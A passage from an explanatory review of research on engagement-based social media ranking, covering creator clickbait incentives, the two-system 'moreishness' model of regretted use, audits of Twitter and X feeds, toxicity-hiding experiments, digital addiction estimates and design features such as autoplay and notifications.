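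Immorlica and colleagues see this as an argument for transparency. If a platform publishes its formula, as X has done with its weights, creators spend less effort working out how to game it and can put more into quality. But although quality is the highest of the three engagement rows when gaming takes no effort, utility (last column) is the lowest, because creators add just enough gaming to cancel out everything the user would have gained. Publishing the formula would therefore improve the articles without making readers any better off.

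### Worse than a random feed

The table also shows the third result, that users can do better with random recommendations than with engagement-based ranking. With random recommendations, creators have no reason to invest in gaming or quality, so the user gets an item made without effort, worth 0.5. With engagement-based ranking, if an item leaves the user any utility, a rival could outrank it with more gaming, so competition drives the user's utility to zero or close to it.

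This depends on effortless content having some value to users. If that value, α, is zero or negative, both systems leave users with nothing. The result also depends on users being alike. Immorlica and colleagues examined a version of the model about watch time, with two types of user. They found that engagement-based ranking can do better than random recommendations when the two types are fairly similar in tolerance, and can do worse when they are far apart.

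Differences between users can also hurt the platform. If users' tolerance for clickbait varies widely, each creator has to aim at one group and can win only a small part of the audience, so they invest little. In one constructed example with *N* groups, average quality is at most 1/*N* when the platform ranks by engagement and two-thirds when it ranks by quality. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, which never happens when users are identical.

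### How well the model fits

Immorlica and colleagues checked the first result against survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top ten tweets in their engagement-based feed and in a chronological one. As a proxy for gaming, they used how angry readers judged a tweet's author to be, and as a proxy for quality, the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets it was 0.05 and 0.004 respectively, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero.

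This is weak support. The researchers suggest that the correlations are low because people rate anger differently. A bigger problem is that likes are a form of engagement. If anger makes people press the like button, angry tweets will get more likes even when nobody has put any work into them. A proper test would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from audience reactions, such as whether the author checked the facts.

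The model's least realistic assumption is that users can tell an item's quality and its level of gaming before they consume it, and so refuse anything with negative utility. Someone who falls for a clickbait headline learns how good the article is only after clicking. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users cannot always judge in advance, and in their clickbait example they interpret refusal as leaving the platform. The model therefore better describes long-term readers of a source, who put up with sensational headlines as long as the articles are good enough. When readers are new to a source, nothing forces its author to add quality, so the link between gaming and quality could disappear and users could end up with negative utility.

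### Exposure as payment

Creators also decide whether to make anything at all. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, treat exposure as the platform's reward to creators. In their model, a creator who expects more viewers works harder, better content attracts more viewers, and the platform sells part of their attention to advertisers. The most profitable algorithm sometimes shows people items that aren't worth their time, because the extra views encourage the creator to produce.

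In Immorlica and colleagues' model, recommendations are bad because the platform rewards the wrong thing, but in Chen and colleagues' model, a platform that can measure quality perfectly would still waste some of its viewers' time. Chen and colleagues find that paying creators can reduce this waste. As advertising becomes more profitable, each view is worth more to the platform, so it prefers to pay creators in cash and recommend more relevant items. At present, creators get most of their income from sources other than platforms. Chen and colleagues cite a projection that sponsored content will provide 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platforms' own payments.

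A platform learns whether a newcomer is any good by showing their work to some users, and a standard algorithm for this treats quality as fixed. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) points out that newcomers choose how much to invest in quality before the platform knows anything about them. Their choice depends on how much additional exposure they can expect from making something better. A newcomer has little reason to make a good first video if a mediocre one would get nearly as many views.

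AI tools change these incentives by making content cheaper to produce. Serra-Garcia also asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to write 360 summaries with the same kinds of goals, and the results resembled those of the freelancers. An instruction to get clicks is therefore enough to cause the shift towards clickbait, even without a human writer who wants the bonus, and a program can follow that instruction thousands of times a day.

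In the model in *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), when one creator publishes careful work, others can improve their own posts with little effort by using AI systems that were trained on that work or that retrieve it from the web. Each creator then has a reason to leave the effort to someone else. The outcome can be that every creator makes little effort, or that their behaviour keeps changing and never reaches an equilibrium. Rules that make creators label AI content can also give them a reason to hide their use of AI, if the label reduces views. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) notes that identical AI-made content can get very different engagement depending on whether the creator discloses the AI use, hides it, or hides it and is found out.

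### Detecting and demoting clickbait

Facebook has tried several ways to push clickbait down its feed. International Business Times' *Facebook continues crackdown on clickbait by tweaking its News Feed formula* describes the 2014 method, which measured how long people spent on a linked page and counted a quick return against the post. In August 2016 the company began assessing the headlines themselves. Poynter (2016) reports that Facebook had sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information and whether they exaggerated, then built a system to recognise similar ones. Facebook also demoted pages that repeatedly posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. Fortune (2016) counted this as the fourth or fifth such change in two years.

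The game between creators suggests one reason why Facebook had to keep trying. Suppose a detector reduces the credit for gaming, so that a post's score is *q* + λ*g* with λ below 1. As long as λ is greater than γ, gaming is still the cheapest way to rise in the ranking, and if users are identical, the equilibrium is exactly the same as before. If γ = 0.1, removing 80% of the credit for gaming changes nothing, while removing 95% makes gaming a waste of money, so creators compete on quality alone. The change would be less abrupt in practice, because detectors make mistakes and users differ, but a demotion could still greatly reduce the reward for clickbait without reducing the amount of it.

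Headlines also vary continuously in how concrete they are, with no natural line between clickbait and everything else. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias recommend that detection systems use graded measures instead of sorting headlines into these two categories.

There is little evidence on the effects of demoting clickbait. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) studied Facebook's demotion of engagement bait, which is related to clickbait but asks people outright to like, share or comment. Recently established news sites lost visits from Facebook relative to Twitter, so the demotion did affect publishers. There was some evidence that the more internet-savvy sites recovered faster, which could mean they learned to avoid the penalty or improved their posts. Users also logged off from Facebook less, relative to Twitter. This is at least consistent with people preferring the new feed,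 though logging off, like clicking, is a behavioural measure.

Upworthy's history is inconclusive. Its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in March 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and the company merged with another publisher in 2017. But the click-through rates in its tests had been falling since 2013. Those tests ran on Upworthy's own pages, where Facebook's ranking could affect who arrived but not which headline they saw. Readers may therefore have been tiring of the style before Facebook introduced its 2016 system.

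Platforms are still working on the problem. On 5 February, Google (2026) announced an update to Discover, its feed of recommended articles, meant to reduce "sensational content and clickbait" and show more in-depth, original articles from sites with expertise in a subject. Google says that in its tests, people found the updated feed more "useful and worthwhile", which is a closer measure of satisfaction than click-through rate.

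## Why people engage with things they do not want

People keep scrolling through posts whose full text is already on the screen, and they reply to politicians they can't stand, so misleading headlines can't be the only reason people engage with things they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe how people can know what they are getting and still consume more of it than they want. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host, deciding whether to refill the bowl, can't tell from the few chips left whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will move the bowl out of reach.

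The platform in their model, like the host, means well. It aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. If it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, it can make its users worse off even without pressure from advertisers. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to improve people's feeds would have the same problem if the plug-in could use only their past activity.

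### Two decision-makers in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues represent a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. The user consumes items one after another, and four numbers determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
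- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "span" of the content.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item, for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it and each one costs *W*, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the two phases gives:

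$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The platform can measure session length but not utility. In the model, System 2 also decides whether to open the app, using an estimate of the session's utility. If the estimate is negative, the user stays away, and session length and utility are both zero.

When *p* is zero, system 2 makes every decision. If the value of an item also stays the same, a longer session means a happier user, and the revealed-preference assumption holds.

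### From ten items to fifteen

Suppose *q* = 0.9, an item is worth 1.5, and the alternative use of the time is worth 1. System 2 then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
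| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

With *p* = 0.5, a session averages 11 items and is worth 4 to the user. Raising *p* to 0.9 would lengthen the average session to 19 items but leave the user worse off by 4, so the user quits.

Suppose a platform raises *p* in small steps and runs an A/B test at each one. Sessions grow from 10 items to 15, so every test looks like a success, but the user's utility falls from 5 to 0. After one more step, the user leaves the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

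A platform with many different users might not notice that anyone had quit. Suppose 5% of users value an item at 1.2 instead of 1.5. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 makes all of them quit, but it lengthens everyone else's sessions from 11.5 items to 14. Average engagement, counting those who left as zero, still rises by 16%, while the utility of those who stay falls from 3.5 to 1.

The model generously assumes that users can estimate what a session is worth. Someone who expects *p* to be 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will keep opening the app expecting a gain of 4 and end up with a loss of 4. It also leaves out habit formation, in which past use changes how much a person wants to use the app later.

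### When more engagement means less utility

A platform controls *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, by choosing features of the content such as topic or length. Each choice produces some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Whether optimising for engagement helps or hurts users depends on the shape of this set.

In the simplest good case, the platform finds better content, so *v* and *q* rise while *p* stays at zero, and engagement and utility rise together. The table above shows the simplest bad case. Most real content is probably somewhere in between, because entertaining items tend to be more enjoyable and harder to stop consuming. If an item's value is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still at 0.9, utility rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, where the session averages 11 items. If the platform keeps raising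 *p* to increase engagement, utility falls to zero by the time sessions average about 18.6 items. The best feed for this user therefore has some impulsive appeal, and a platform that removed everything with that appeal would make the user worse off.

The platform can't tell from session length alone which case it is in. A session of 15 items is worth nothing to the user if *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.83. If *q* = 0.933 and *p* = 0, the user also stays for 15 items but wants all of them, and the session is worth 7.5.

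Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content available isn't the most useful, there are only two possible reasons: it is more moreish, or it has a longer span (*q*) and a lower value per item (*v*). The second reason doesn't require impulsiveness. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. If a good course has *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, a user with no system 1 watches 10 videos and gains 5. If a padded version has *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.95, the same user watches 20 videos, which doubles engagement, but gains only 4.

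They also describe when engagement is safe to maximise. If no available content is very moreish, and all of it has about the same value per item, the most engaging content gives users nearly the most utility they could have. A tool for finding academic papers might come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with angry politics and short videos clearly doesn't.

A platform can tell the cases apart by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if *q* is greater than *p*, satisfaction rises with length once sessions are long enough, and if *p* is greater than *q*, it eventually falls. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. But trying to eliminate unwanted time would be a mistake, because people who never visit have none, and in the in-between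 case above, the user is best off with one unwanted item in every eleven.

The same algebra applies to design features such as reminders to take a break. When a platform mixes several kinds of content, the feed behaves as if it had the weighted average of their *p*, *q* and *v*. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a break for the user whose 15-item sessions are worth nothing, and the break has no value, no impulsive appeal, and no effect on how much more the user wants. Sessions shorten to about 14 items, including the breaks, and utility rises from 0 to about 0.9. On a feed that wasn't already moreish, the breaks would interrupt the user without helping.

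### An audit of Twitter's feed

If the model is right about real feeds, ranking by engagement should promote some things that people, on reflection, say they don't want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read it. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed participants all the tweets in random order and asked questions about each one.

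The design addresses two problems that had weakened earlier studies. Emotional posts attract more engagement, but a feed could also be full of them because the user chose to follow emotional accounts, so the researchers used the reverse-chronological feed as a baseline that reflects those choices. People may also prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them, so the researchers asked about each tweet individually.

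| Ranked feed compared with reverse-chronological feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side afterwards | +0.08 |

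If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed. A difference of 0.24 would put it above 59%. Both shifts are moderate. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave a similar pattern when it labelled the same tweets, so the shifts don't depend only on how participants read them.

Milli and colleagues expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its algorithms for whether people come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

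For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. They did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. So for political tweets, people's behaviour did not match their stated preferences.

This doesn't apply to everything in a feed. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research in which engagement with sports or fashion reflected interest, while engagement with politics often came from anger. Its example is Kamala Harris's X account, where many comments appear to come from people with opposing views who would probably rather not follow her. The audit also covers only the top of the feed of Chrome users who took paid surveys. It shows a gap between behaviour and stated preference,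 which the two-system model can explain, but it includes no observations of people acting on impulse.

### A feed built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a third feed, made up of the collected tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side than the ranked feed. But it may also have reinforced people's existing views, because users tended to value political tweets that they agreed with.

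The simulation is exploratory, and part of its result is nearly automatic because the same person rated how angry a tweet was and whether they wanted more like it. Anyone who finds anger unpleasant will lower both scores. The simulation also chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and nobody used the resulting feed. Over months, creators would adapt to it as they do to any other ranking.

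### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) compared the values people hold with the values that X's ranking promotes. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, who each completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected each user's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

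They compared these results with people's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is −1 when one ordering is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with the user's values, so to some extent people follow accounts that share their values. Posts that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.150. The table shows the results by party, along with the values in posts that people engaged with in the following 24 hours.

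| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Liked by the user | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns to predict those replies, and the feed then shows them more of these posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but the formula Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

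The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data come from 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The study was observational, and according to the paper, an experiment still has to test the explanation. The study's own data also allow another explanation. The posts with the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so the ranking may partly reflect what is popular on the site. A replication found the same difference between the parties, though the correlation for Republicans became slightly positive, at 0.037.

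The study measured values rather than anger. X most promoted posts about conformity to rules, security in society, and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The paper found that Democrats were more likely to reply to content they disagreed with, but that users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with. Stanford HAI overgeneralises the result for replies when it summarises the paper as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

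Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since confirmed part of the mechanism. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier said that X had fixed this in July with a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts, and that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data for the reduction, but a higher weight for friends' posts should push strangers' provocations down the feed. All of the study's data predate the change.

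Several of the same researchers also built a tool that lets people re-rank their X feed by choosing which values they want to see. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, found almost no relationship between the resulting order and X's own. The average correlation was 0.06, on a scale that also runs from −1 to 1, and individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. They conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want in their feeds. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation near zero, because someone who asks for more posts about nature will get a new order from almost any feed, including one they were happy with.

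### Hiding toxic posts

Audits can find unwanted content in a feed, but measuring the effect of removing it requires an experiment. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022 to install a browser extension. The extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen half of the participants for the next six weeks. It hid any text that a trained classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Other posts moved up to fill the gaps, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the extension did.

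The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms had tried to show, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Time on Facebook then fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and the number of advertisements offered there fell by 27%. Time on YouTube fell by 6.8%. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly, but people opened the site 1.4 fewer times a day. An index combining all the measures of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. With a stricter method of calculating the uncertainty, that fall is significant only at the 10% level, although the evidence for the effect on Facebook is stronger.

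People opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but the number of likes and posts fell only slightly on Facebook and not at all on Twitter. Toxic posts seem to have led people to open the comments privately, out of curiosity, more than to endorse something publicly with a like. Participants' own posts were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

People chose to use the sites less once the extension hid toxic posts, so by the logic of revealed preference it made them worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues respond with the example of someone who hates seeing toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath. More toxicity raises this person's engagement but lowers their welfare. In the two-system model, hiding those posts would reduce *p*, so shorter sessions could leave the person better off.

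Their data don't show which description is right. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, which nearly made up for the time they stopped spending on the three platforms. They may have been looking for something they missed or moving from one moreish feed to another. Engagement fell most among people who had seen the most toxicity beforehand, which we'd expect whether those people liked it or were the least able to ignore it. In a final survey, which about half the participants answered, the extension had no significant effect on wellbeing or on how much people would pay to keep it for another month. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction.

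A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people came closer to measuring welfare. The researchers varied how toxic a set of posts was, counted who clicked to see the comments, and asked how much money each person would need to read similar posts in a later task. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. There was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Adding swearing to a post didn't change how much they wanted, and they found it more entertaining than the clean version. "Toxic" therefore covers some posts people would rather avoid and others they enjoy. In the 2025 abstract, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned. In the abstract of the May 2026 revision, they no longer mention welfare and emphasise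 the trade-off between toxicity and engagement.

That trade-off gives a platform a financial reason to keep content that its users would be better off without. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if the content increases the time people spend there. Harmful content makes users less willing to pay for a subscription, so a platform funded by subscriptions has no such incentive unless people use it mainly because others do.

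How much engagement a platform loses by reducing toxicity probably depends on the method. Kalra (2024) replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts in an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Exposure to posts attacking minorities fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%. A random feed also removes posts people love, so most of that loss may have nothing to do with toxicity. Northwestern University (2026) reports a less drastic change, a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific users and promoted constructive dialogue. Researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a reverse-chronological one. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the study measured enjoyment by survey, and a company that sells advertisements would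 also care about time spent.

### Are survey answers only aspirations?

Much of the case against engagement relies on what people say they want. But someone can tell a researcher that they want fewer angry tweets without having to give any up. If they then read angry tweets for an hour, a sceptic can reasonably argue that their behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their survey answer, which describes the person they would like to be.

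Some evidence supports this view. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. But their idea of an ideal feed partly reflected what they thought other people should see and which content deserved to spread. They also considered the balance of the whole feed, not just each post. These are opinions about good editing, and someone can sincerely hold them without wanting to read the resulting feed every evening. People also aren't especially good at recognising a feed built from their own stated values. In experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, participants did so 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% when several were, both better than chance.

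Participants in the Twitter audit answered a more personal question: whether they wanted to see such tweets when they used Twitter. Their answers don't look like an attempt to make a good impression. Someone who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have asked for more tweets from the other side, but the feed built from these answers risked showing people more tweets from their own side.

People's behaviour on X also fits their stated values, as long as the behaviour is deliberate. Those values predicted whom they followed, what they liked and what they reposted. If the values were only aspirations, it would be surprising to find them in thousands of small choices. Following and reposting are public, so people may be performing when they do them. Performance is a weaker explanation for likes, which X hid from everyone except the post's author in June 2024, before the study began. But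 the correlation was lower for likes than for reposts, so performance may still explain part of the link between values and behaviour.

Money is a useful check because it gives people a reason to answer honestly. The amounts people would pay to keep the extension that hid toxic posts were inconclusive. The amounts they wanted to be paid to read such posts suggest that hateful posts make people worse off despite attracting clicks, but give no sign that swearing does.

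Return visits may be a better guide to utility than session length. In the two-system model, system 1 can prolong a session but can't start one, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. Live tests by Zou and colleagues fit this. Giving less weight to clicks on videos that people soon abandoned brought slightly more users back the next day, while total time mostly fell. Habit can also bring people back, so return visits are an imperfect measure of utility.

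Even with perfect data, people would disagree about which system's preferences to count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only system 2's matter, so in their model a user who spends an evening on silly videos gains nothing from the last nine. Suppose each item also gives system 1 a passing pleasure worth 0.25. The 19-item session that was worth −4 to the user would then be worth 0.75. Someone who thinks such pleasures are part of a good life would call that evening a small success. Someone replying to an enraging post is harder to classify, because they may be acting on impulse or may care deeply about arguing with people they believe are wrong. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably do want to engage with others across political lines, and that the 19 values in the study may not include that wish.

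## Habit, compulsive use and effects on wellbeing

People who call an app addictive may mean that users spend more time on it than they wish, that using it today makes them want it more tomorrow, or that some users have a clinical disorder comparable to problem gambling. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, someone can regret an hour of scrolling every evening without wanting more each week, or form a habit they are glad to have, such as exercise. The model with two decision-makers explains regretted time but leaves out habit, so it can't be used to study how regret and habit combine.

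### Separating habit from self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combines habit formation and self-control problems in one economic model, estimated with an experiment on 1,933 American adults with Android phones. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

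The model divides time into three-week periods. A person's past use builds up a habit stock *s*, which grows with current use *x* and fades at a rate set by ρ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

In the simplest version, which the data turned out to fit well, use in each period is

$$x_t = \frac{a + \zeta s_t + \gamma - p_t}{b}$$

Here *a* is how much the person likes the apps for reasons other than habit, ζ is how much the habit stock adds to that, *p* is the price of an hour's use, and *b* determines how strongly use responds to price. γ is temptation, the extra pull, in dollars per hour, that the person feels at the moment of use and would leave out when planning ahead. If γ is zero, the person has no self-control problem, however strong the habit.

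The researchers used two treatments to tell habit and temptation apart. They paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, but no money for setting them. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached one could extend it only after a delay or not at all.

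After a bonus for using their phones less ends, people have a reason to keep their use down only if the period of lower use has changed how much they want to use them, so the bonus measures habit. The limits measure self-control, because someone who always uses their phone as planned gains nothing from them.

| Three-week period | Bonus | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
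| 3 | In force | −56 minutes |
| 4 | Ended | −19 minutes |
| 5 | Ended | −12 minutes |

How the effect fades gives an estimate of ρ, which in the model equals 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.3 with unrounded figures. An extra minute of daily use in one period then directly adds 0.34 minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after that.

Participants predicted this persistence quite accurately but did little about it. Someone who took full account of habit would have started cutting down before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. In the model, that early reduction is about 16 minutes a day. Participants actually cut their use by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period.

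The limit tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, about 78% of the people offered the tool still had limits tight enough to affect them, and the average participant was willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. People with neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just told them how much they had been using.

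### Does self-control account for a third of use?

The widely quoted result that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use depends on an estimate of temptation, expressed as a price per hour. The bonus, which acted as a price of $2.50 an hour, reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first period. A price of about $1.09 an hour would achieve the same reduction, so temptation is estimated at about $1.09 an hour.

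Habit then roughly doubles the effect. If temptation permanently raises daily use by a minute, the stronger habit adds about 0.49 minutes, which add another 0.24, and so on, for a total of about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, or 31% of 153 minutes.

The doubling is a prediction of the model, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt it. The effect of the limits should have grown as people lost their habit, but it shrank a little, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The part they measured directly is about 16% of use. That could be too low, since people could often override their limits, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave more than 31%. But the surveys helped people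 set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own. About half the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

Individuals vary widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users, while estimates of the benefit people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can therefore use a service more than they want to and still be better off with it.

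People also often seem to open apps with little thought. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2025) tested prompts on young people's phones, one of which asked a question every fifth time they opened social media. During school hours, participants became half as likely to use social media. The effects were larger for heavy users and people with low self-control, as the model predicts.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

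Ranking chooses the next item, while other design features determine how easily people move on to it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a test for telling harmful features from enjoyable ones. Under their test, a feature is harmful if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it.

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 American subscribers switched it off while another 38 left it on. The study then compared their viewing records with those from the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between programmes grew by only about 24 seconds, but that seems to have given people enough time to decide to stop. The time between sessions didn't change, so autoplay seems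 to prolong viewing without bringing people back sooner.

The result is mixed, however, by the test of advance choice. Participants had mostly felt in control of their viewing beforehand, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects. They also knew whether autoplay was on, because they had changed the setting themselves.

Infinite scroll loads more items as the user nears the end of the page, so the feed has no natural stopping point. The evidence that this matters is weaker. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, had 20 young adults try four versions of TikTok's feed. Having to tap to play each video raised their average score on a scale of felt control from 4.56 to 5.25. Replacing infinite scroll with a "load more" button raised it from 4.56 to 4.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers ended each session,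 so the study can't show whether either change would make people stop sooner.

Even so, people preferred the button. One participant opened TikTok to be carried along and would have found tapping every video frustrating. Participants also overestimated how long they had been scrolling, by an average of four and a half minutes in the normal version, although the usual worry is that people lose track of time and underestimate it.

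### Notifications

Notifications bring people back to an app, and the most informative evidence on them comes from the companies' own experiments. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. The team kept the test going for a year because it expected more satisfied users to eventually use Facebook more. After an initial drop, use gradually recovered, and by the end these users were using Facebook more than before. A two-week A/B test would have led the company to keep sending the notifications.

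Instagram used to choose which notifications to send by their predicted click-through rate, but people often click on a notification when they would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that engineers replaced the click-through rate with an estimate of how much each notification changes what the person does. Instagram could then send far fewer notifications without any decline in engagement.

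Turning off notifications may help users less than they hope. In a randomised trial of 205 people, a week without push notifications changed neither how often they checked their phones nor their total screen time. Data from 138 iPhone users, reported by Penn State, suggest that silencing a phone can even backfire, particularly for people who worry about missing out. Notifications do seem to affect concentration. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* cites an experiment in which 221 students reported more inattention when their alerts were on, and a study of French students in which more frequent notifications were associated with poorer attention but screen time was not.

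### Unpredictable rewards

Critics often compare feeds to slot machines. The comparison comes from experiments in which animals pressed a lever most persistently when food arrived after an unpredictable number of presses, a pattern psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. On social media, the reward might be a like on one's post or a good video after several dull ones.

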